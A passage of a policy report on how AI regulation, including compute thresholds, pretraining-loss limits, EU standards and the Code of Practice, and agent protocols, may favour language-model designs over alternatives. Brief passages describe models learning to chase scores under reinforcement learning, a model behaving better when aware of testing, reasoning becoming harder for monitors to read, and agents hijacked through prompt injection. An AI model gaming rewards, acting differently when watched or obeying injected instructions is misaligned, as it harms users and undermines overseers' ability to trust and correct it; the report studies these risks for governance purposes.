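Distillation, like sparsity, can make a language model more capable without much more training computation. A small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, R1. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with about 9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The EU includes the computation used to generate training data in a model's total, so it counts some of the larger model's contribution. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for distillation cost more than $5 million.

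A developer can also let the model compute for longer when it answers. A model with 50 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁴ = 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. Ten billion such answers use 10²⁵ FLOP, and none of it counts as training.

Thresholds did not create these techniques. A sparse model with a sixth of the active parameters of a dense one also takes roughly a sixth as much compute to train on the same text, which is enough reason to build one. Staying below a threshold also avoids legal obligations, but this matters only to a developer who expects to land close to it. If thresholds were influencing design, an unusual number of models should have training totals just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, as reported incomes cluster just below a jump in tax. This is hard to check because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret.

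### What regulators learn about

A threshold also determines which systems a regulator sees. If only large general-purpose models trigger duties, the regulator will receive reports on those models, hire people who understand them and buy tools to test them. In 2025 the Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating general-purpose models, including software for testing agents. That is a sensible use of the money given where the risks are now, but officials may know very little about a different kind of system when one reaches them.

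American nuclear regulators wrote their rules around light-water reactors, which put other designs at a disadvantage. It is too early to say whether AI regulators will do the same. The AI Act has a partial safeguard, since a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risky model that no threshold covers.

### A first filter or a poor measure of risk?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to identify general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. More compute tends to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is still time to prepare, and an outsider can check it against records of chip use. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small developers and most academics.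 Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter and then look at the model's actual capabilities. They do not think compute should determine what precautions a model needs.

Sara Hooker, who also described the "hardware lottery", disagreed that the filter works well enough. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation at run time all weaken it. Smaller models often beat older, much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the previous year's Falcon 180B on many tests, although its training used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon's total by the 6ND rule. Hooker suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

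The significance of a given number of FLOP also depends on the field. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this, but their case depends on the threshold being in roughly the right place, and it doesn't stay there for long. Kembery cites an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. At that rate, reaching a given ability would take a tenth of the compute after about 28 months, though the uncertainty in the estimate gives a range of 18 to 43 months. On the central estimate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the time of the October 2023 executive order would have needed only 10²⁵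 by early 2026.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that a threshold based only on 10²⁶ FLOP would miss capable models, and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user there points out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

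The disclosure supports Hooker's view of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that American states chose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run passing that threshold. If leading models can stay below the threshold, it does not work as the filter that Heim and Koessler intended.

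Lowering the threshold fixes this but brings in more developers. Anthropic has called for 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, and McCandlish expects that level to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained in October 2026 that the draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that established laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* compares the proposed threshold with a frontier of about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher.

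Anthropic's disclosure four days later undermined that comparison by showing that some frontier models needed less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But Sacks has a point about costs. DeepSeek put the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million. At the same rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and newer chips make it cheaper. If safety testing and reporting cost $1 million, they would add 6% to the cost of that run, but only 0.6% to the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A 10²⁵ threshold is therefore better than 10²⁶ at identifying frontier models for now, but it places a heavier burden on a newcomer trying an unfamiliar method at scale, unless the law also exempts small companies.

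### Chip export controls as a natural experiment

Developers' responses to a threshold are hard to observe, but the United States has imposed a much harsher limit on developers in China. In October 2022 it banned exports to China of chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Chinese developers were short of computing power in a way that American and European developers were not, so comparing their designs should show whether limits on inputs change how systems are designed.

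The controls changed the design of chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept nearly all the arithmetic speed of its H100 for AI work but cut the speed of the main links between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the government closed this loophole by limiting arithmetic performance itself. Nvidia then produced the H20, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. Arithmetic speed matters most in training, while memory often matters more when a trained model is generating answers. So a control aimed largely at training led to a chip better suited to running models.

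There is also good evidence that chip restrictions affected how DeepSeek built its models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, and its engineers explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that slow links between the chips influenced the design. The model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, but the router may choose experts on at most four machines, which limits the traffic between them. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and wrote low-level code to manage communication. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

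Whether the controls caused the wider shift to sparse models is disputed, because companies that faced no chip ban also made the shift. Researchers at Google published the modern form of the technique in 2017, the French company Mistral released a well-known sparse model in December 2023, and Meta and OpenAI followed with sparse open-weight models in 2025. Alibaba, which did face a ban, released a dense 72-billion-parameter model as its leading open-weight system in September 2024. If the controls had forced Chinese companies into sparsity, Alibaba should have switched sooner, and the unrestricted companies should have had less reason to switch.

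Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3's low cost was about what the industry's normal rate of improvement would predict. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and favours the controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement, but the history of sparse models supports his argument. Hybrid attention shows the same pattern, since Nvidia and IBM use it, as do Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

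The experiment is also far from clean, because companies had ways around the chip shortage. DeepSeek's parent company had bought thousands of chips before the ban, and others rented computers abroad or obtained smuggled chips. Companies could also turn to distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training.

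The chip export controls probably sped up work on efficiency and determined some engineering details. They did not push any leading Chinese developer away from large pretrained transformers. A compute threshold only adds legal obligations and leaves the chips on sale, so it is even less likely to push developers to a different approach.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

If efficient training makes compute a poor guide, regulators could instead measure what the training achieved. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. A lower loss, meaning better prediction, should therefore indicate greater general ability.

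Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, as an industry standard rather than a law. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes him as expecting new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

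He also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the new rate, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four months. At the old rate, reaching those levels would take between one and a half and two and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits its test set is small, so the acceleration may be partly an artefact.

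A limit on loss would improve on counting FLOP in two respects. It would treat the dense and sparse models of the earlier example alike if they predicted text equally well, and it would keep up with better algorithms, because a more efficient method reaches the limit with less computation.

Comparing companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total −log p of 120 over all its tokens. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens has an average loss of 0.92, while one that uses 180 shorter tokens has a loss of 0.67 and appears to have passed a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would restrain Anthropic first. Dividing by the number of characters instead fixes this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that an adjustment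 would be easy.

### Kaplan's reply

In December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he argued that loss makes a poor limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. His evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 give the figures:

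| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses can be compared only within each company. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, so a limit a little below GPT-4's loss would have restrained very little of the progress in between.

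Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to lead developers to start with a smaller pretrained model and apply much more reinforcement learning, or even to move some next-word prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not count it. He thinks this is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and if even one rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave.

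To support this, Kaplan released results for four models that went through later training at the same time. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the scores improved as the pretrained model got stronger:

- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts. It comes from only four models, all from one company, and they differ in the strength of the pretrained model, not in the amount of reinforcement learning. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which may be why it behaved better.

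Some evidence also counts against Kaplan's view. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read. Stronger pretraining may therefore weaken one of the main safety advantages of language models, their readable reasoning. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve as well. He may be right about the balance of risks, but neither company has published a direct comparison of a small model trained with heavy reinforcement learning and a large one trained with little.

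The figures show that a limit on loss, like a compute threshold, would leave developers within the dominant approach and shift their effort to whatever the limit does not measure. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Qualified support from the AI Futures Project

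The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the limit would be worth having anyway. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI down.

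They share Kaplan's worry about later training. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. But they see this as a reason to add other limits, not to reject this one.

They worry more about what they call overhang, where companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then make very fast progress once the limit ended or somebody broke it. They would therefore prefer to restrict the discovery of new pretraining methods too. Such a restriction would slow the dominant approach more reliably. But depending on how it defined pretraining, it could do much more harm to alternatives than the limit itself, because it would also cover research into safer pretraining methods.

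Larsen and colleagues also explain how a company could cheat. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but Kaplan lists subtler tricks, such as changing how training slows down at the end. He adds that a worse loss does a company almost no harm, because customers don't pay for a low loss, whereas a worse capability score usually means a worse product. Larsen and colleagues are more optimistic, provided a competent third party checks the results and the industry keeps improving the standard.

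### Designs that have no pretraining loss

Loss is a convenient measure for ordinary language models because they assign a probability to each next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of a whole passage, which is used to calculate the loss. Other designs produce that probability less easily or not at all.

Because a text diffusion model fills in many positions at once, its developer can usually calculate only an upper bound on the loss, so the model looks worse at prediction than it is. LeCun's world models are even harder to compare, because they give each possible future an energy instead of a probability. Turning energies into probabilities would require adding up a term for every possible future, which is not practical, and the result would describe video or robot movements instead of text. AlphaFold predicts the positions of atoms rather than text. The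 loss of an additive model for pneumonia measures how well the model predicts deaths, so comparing it with a chatbot's loss would be meaningless.

Scientist AI is the most awkward case because its designers avoid training the Predictor to continue text as a person would. It might reason very well and still have a high loss on the next word, so how well it imitates people would be a poor measure of how powerful or dangerous it was.

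The effect on these designs depends on how the standard treats systems without a comparable figure. If it exempts them, the limit creates a much stronger incentive to move away from next-word prediction than a compute threshold does, because the leading companies would have to stop at the limit while others carried on. That might help Scientist AI, but it would give just as much help to the brain-like learners that Byrnes considers harder to make safe than language models.

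The opposite rule, under which every advanced model must show an acceptable loss, would shut out developers who have no loss to report. Even if a standard allowed for them, auditors could suspect them of evasion. Kaplan names text diffusion as one way to make a model's loss look worse, and Larsen and colleagues wonder whether switching to predicting several tokens at once, or to predicting hidden words in the middle of a text, should count as gaming. An auditor would see the same change in the training objective whether a company had made it for speed, for safety or to get round the limit.

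## How do technical standards and approval tests build in assumptions about design?

Technical standards and approval tests can favour the dominant approach to AI, even though they rarely specify which kind to build, because the people who write them start from the systems they know. Most of the European Union's AI standards are unfinished, so the best evidence so far comes from a voluntary code for the most capable models. Parts of that code make sense only for a language model, though much of it would suit any design.

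### How a familiar system becomes the test

Suppose officials want to know whether an AI system would help someone make a poison. Most systems in use are chatbots, and a safe chatbot refuses dangerous requests, so the drafters of the standard write a test of 1,000 such requests and set a minimum share that a system must refuse. Testing firms train their staff to write and disguise these requests, and buy software that sends text and scores the replies. A company that has passed once keeps its results, paperwork and the employees who know what assessors expect, so its next chatbot is cheaper to get approved.

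Suppose another company submits a narrow tool that estimates how toxic a molecule is from its structure. The tool cannot refuse a request, because it never receives one in words. Someone could still misuse it to search for poisons, but finding that out would take a different test, which somebody would have to design and pay for. Like the American scrubber rule of 1977, the refusal test measures how much a safeguard stops, when officials wanted to know how much harm gets through.

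Rules can fit a technology poorly without keeping it out. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which lawmakers wrote rules for single-task systems and then applied them to general models. Evaluators can easily test a tool that predicts loan defaults by holding back some past loans and counting the correct predictions, but a general model has no single task to score. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill that would require developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output, a requirement that suits a credit model but not a chatbot.

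Language models spread anyway, and legislators rewrote their drafts to cover them. But ChatGPT had a huge number of users before most of these rules applied. A small laboratory with a prototype can't expect lawmakers to do the same for it.

### Meeting the minimum and stopping there

A standard can also fail to reward a design for being safer than the minimum. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a company that sells an AI system and chooses how open the system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy only if the system meets a required minimum of openness. Regulators can fine the company for harm only if evidence turns up.

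In the model, the company meets the floor exactly and goes no further. Its effort to reduce harm, e, is

e = (F/k)(H + Δ)

up to the point where no harm is left. F is the scale of the penalty, k is the cost of reducing harm, H measures the company's exposure to evidence that it or its customer produces, and Δ measures exposure to independent audits. Customers who can't easily switch supplier have less reason to look for problems, which lowers H. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance when the company meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

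In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing.

| Situation | Switching cost | Independent audits (Δ) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no audits | 9 | 0 | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no audits | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Easier to switch, with audits | 1 | 1 | 0% |

With these numbers, the audits alone would be enough, because the equation also gives no harm when Δ is 1 and the switching cost stays at 9. The numbers are illustrative, and the model is not based on data.

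In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers accept every product that meets the minimum standard. Burnat and Davidson do not compare designs, but their model implies that a company that spent more on a safer design would win no extra sales from it. The company would benefit only through lower penalties than its rivals, and that advantage depends on somebody finding evidence of harm in the rivals' products.

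### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must meet broad requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Much of the detail comes from harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

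No company has to use a harmonised standard, but for most firms the incentive to do so is "impractical to ignore", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. A developer with an unusual design can instead argue that it complies with the text of the Act, but this takes more legal work and offers less certainty. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a company that applies the harmonised standards may assess its own product, while one that departs from them needs an outside body to do it, which adds a direct cost.

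CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, write the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21, and they do not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation *Bias baked in* (2025) used online searches to identify 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%, while 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The count leaves out anyone who did not advertise the role, and Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying. But the European Commission accepted that industry supplies most of the participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

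Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told the group that a drafting team often starts with no text and asks participants to send some in. He said a company can submit its internal policy and so "set the frame". A company's policy describes its own products, so current designs could plausibly become the reference without anyone trying to exclude a rival. His account does not show that any particular clause favours language models. More than half of the company representatives were European, and many came from industries such as medical devices and telecoms.

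In November 2026 the European Ombudsman rejected a complaint that the European Commission had supervised the standard-setting process badly (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but suggested ways to make the drafting more transparent.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can comment on a draft standard during a public enquiry, even without belonging to a national standards body. Delays have weakened this safeguard by leading CEN and CENELEC to announce a faster procedure in October 2025, which they call exceptional and temporary. If the enquiry goes well, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on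 CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A developer who points out that a test cannot work for its design might therefore be subject to that test until the next version.

The hurry follows two missed deadlines. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) cites the missing standards as one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

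| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| Mid-2026 | Amendments to the AI Act postpone the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to standalone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products |

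The first standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, has had legal effect since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers how a company organises and documents its work, so it has little bearing on what kind of AI the company builds. The other standards were still in development that month. Standards that contain technical tests are more likely to favour a particular design, but it is too early to say whether the remaining standards will do so.

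### What the Code of Practice assumes

The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote over nine months and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code gives no presumption of conformity and that developers may show compliance in other ways. But the Commission's guidelines suggest that developers who do so could compare their own measures with those in the Code, which leaves the Code as the benchmark. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter could also shape what governments outside Europe expect of frontier developers.

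The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for models with systemic risk, mostly those above the AI Act's compute threshold. Several of its duties assume a language model. Developers must list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and hand over the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before the user writes anything. The suggested tests include sets of questions and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Developers must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

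The drafters allowed for some variety. Outside evaluators must get access to a model's written reasoning only "if available", and to a version without safety training only "if it exists". Developers may choose test methods that suit their model. The chapter also says that alternative safety methods deserve recognition if they work at least as well and are more efficient, though it is unclear whether a safer but more expensive method would qualify.

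Other provisions help companies that already have approved models. A developer can give outside evaluators less access, and update its reports less often, if it shows that its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. A company releasing its fifth similar model probably has such a reference, but a company releasing the first model of a new kind may not.

Vague wording can also give familiar designs an advantage. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without saying what this means. Laboratories and evaluators can fall back on existing practices for language models, such as sending prompts through an online connection, but for a new design they would have to negotiate all the terms of access.

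The experts who led the drafting recognized that the Code would become outdated. They recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for tracking changes at the frontier of AI development.

### An illustration: a planner with a verified safety layer

This example applies real duties to an invented company that builds a general-purpose planner for operating office and laboratory software. Users state a goal in a formal language. A learned world model predicts what each action would do, and a search procedure chooses a plan. A small verified program then blocks any action not proven to stay within fixed limits. The planner runs only on the company's servers. The Commission classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the company signs the Code.

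The planner easily meets the duty to use safety measures that withstand attack. The Code's examples include techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which comes close to describing the verified program. Customers never receive the model itself, so they cannot simply remove that program.

The duty to define risk tiers fits this design badly. For the main risks, such as cyberattacks, developers must define tiers by what the model is capable of. The planner might be able to work out how to break into a hospital's network, and the proof limits what it can do with that ability but doesn't remove it. The company may add risk estimates to its tiers, and the proof would count towards those, but the company can't replace the capability tiers with a proven limit on behaviour.

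Evidence from tests and proofs is also hard to compare. If a system completes n independent test tasks without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 3/n. A thousand runs without a failure would show a rate below about 0.3%, but showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million. A proof can establish that rate directly, but only if the world model is accurate, and an assessor who knew only how to run tests could not judge whether it was.

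The company cannot list the planner's forbidden topics or provide its system prompt, as required, because the planner blocks actions, whatever the topic, and has no standing instructions in text. The drafters did not add "if available" to this requirement. The company could write "none" and attach the planner's formal specification, which describes the permitted behaviour more exactly than a prompt would. A sensible official would probably accept this, but persuading them would take time. Developers of molten-salt reactors similarly had to ask for exemptions from rules about fuel tubes that their reactors didn't have.

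### Does neutral wording protect newcomers?

Lawmakers often try to avoid such problems through technology neutrality, the principle that law should regulate effects or functions without favouring a particular technology. The EU wrote this principle into its telecoms rules in 2002, and the Commission described the AI Act as technology-neutral in 2021. The Act's definition of AI covers both systems that reason from rules and systems that learn from data. Under one clause, if developers build a system without training a model, most of the duties on data apply only to their test data.

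The definition of a general-purpose model is less neutral. Wang and colleagues point out that it mentions large amounts of data and "self-supervision at scale", which is how developers pretrain language models. The definition gives this method as an example, so a general model of another kind could still qualify.

In 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to special rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, arguing that the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology. They lost, but if they had won, the Act would have covered particular uses of ChatGPT and largely ignored the underlying model.

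Wang and colleagues mostly favour technology-neutral rules, because a rule tied to a technique goes out of date and developers can avoid it by switching to another technique with the same risks. They would accept technical criteria only when neutral rules are impractical, the risk is severe and plausibly due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. In 2010, the legal scholar Paul Ohm made a case for surveillance laws that name a technology, because legislators have to decide again whether they still want such a law once it becomes outdated.

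The main weakness of neutral wording is that somebody has to fill in the details. The Code calls for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, a phrase that could apply to any design, but in practice the state of the art consists of tests developed for language models. The design choice is therefore made in a technical document, where fewer people will notice it than if it were in the law.

Neutral rules protect newcomers best when regulators can measure the result they care about. A hospital can count the pneumonia cases a system misses, and the count means the same for a neural network and an additive model. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a general model will contribute to a catastrophe, so regulators examine methods and paperwork, and incumbents have had years of practice with both.

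### Agents and the protocols that connect them

Agents need separate treatment because they depend on outside tools as well as on a model. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. A month earlier, NIST had described an agent system as a generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools, in a request for public advice on agent security.

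That description fits nearly every agent on sale. A standard based on it would probably require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A planner that takes only formal goals might not need those defences, but it would need checks on its world model that the standard would not include.

Companies have already settled on some interfaces without the government. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. Connecting 5 applications to 20 tools could take 100 separate connectors without a shared format, but only 25 with one, because each application and each tool needs a single connector.

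A company whose tools use MCP can switch language models more easily, which weakens any single supplier's hold. But every new tool that supports the protocol also makes it more attractive to agent developers, whose adoption in turn encourages more toolmakers to support it. This mutual reinforcement, which also occurs with railway gauges, is largely missing when people only chat with a model.

A different kind of AI could use the same connections, though with more difficulty. An MCP tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs. The description of a payment tool might be "Sends money to a supplier", with an amount and an account number as inputs. A language model can usually infer what the payment requires and what it changes. A planner that relies on proofs needs an explicit statement that the account must hold enough money and that the payment reduces the balance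 by the same amount, and MCP has no standard way to express this. Toolmakers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but under the specification, applications should not rely on such labels from servers they don't trust.

MCP therefore helps alternatives that work alongside language models more than those that would replace them. A protein-structure predictor can become a tool that any agent can use. A monitor like LawZero's Guardrail could sit between an agent and its tools and check every request, since all requests use the same format. A planner would need formal descriptions of thousands of tools, which would take a lot of work to write, although language models could probably draft many of them.

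### Testing before release in the United States

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), calls the result licensing in practice.

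Outsiders know little about what a model has to do to pass. In early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

Earlier work by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gives some idea of how the government tests models. In 2025 the centre compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, using question sets, programming and hacking tasks, and attempts to hijack agents with malicious instructions. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. All of these tests require a system that reads and writes text.

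There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. Published questions about weapons could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass. But secrecy favours companies that have been through the process, because each review teaches them what officials worry about. A newcomer with an unusual system could not find out whether the tests would work on it. For now the problem is hypothetical, because the framework covers only top models and no alternative to the dominant approach has reached that level.

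### Telling newcomers what is enough

Standards can also make it easier to enter a market. Without further guidance, a start-up that has to show "appropriate" risk management must pay lawyers to guess what a regulator will accept, and a large company can afford better advice. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and turn regulation into usable engineering practice. The EU accepted part of this argument when it postponed the high-risk rules. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one aim of the delay was to let companies see the standards before the duties began.

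Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) are less optimistic in *Making digital regulation work*. They expect technical standards to be barriers to entry, particularly for start-ups, because compliance has significant annual costs. They also estimate that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. The first rules for high-risk systems apply on 2 December 2027, so companies will have less time than that for any standard published after early December 2026. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has business interests in the outcome of the rules.

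How much a newcomer gains from a standard depends on what it specifies. A start-up that screens job applicants with a short list of readable rules can follow EN 18286 about as easily as a rival with a neural network, because the standard requires both to organise and document their work. The start-up would gain much less from a standard whose tests worked only on neural networks. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Adding small companies to the committees would help alternative designs only if some of those companies were building such designs.

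## Does liability law freeze current practice or reward safer designs?

Liability law, which determines who pays when a product hurts someone, can either freeze current practice or reward safer designs. A safer but unusual design puts its maker at a disadvantage if courts judge care by what the rest of the industry does. It gives its maker an advantage if companies must pay for any harm they cause, or if courts expect other companies to match the design once one company has shown that it works. The best evidence comes from American medical devices, where liability has encouraged invention more often than it has suppressed it, with one serious exception.

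### One safer design under different rules

Suppose a company sells an AI system that advises 10,000 patients a year on their medicines. The usual design injures five of them, and an unusual design would injure two. Each injury costs $100,000, and the unusual design costs an extra $100,000 a year to run. Switching would prevent $300,000 of harm for $100,000, so society would gain $200,000. The table shows what the company itself would pay in damages and extra running costs.

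| Rule | Usual design | Unusual design | Company's gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with industry custom as the test | $0 | $300,000 | −$300,000 |
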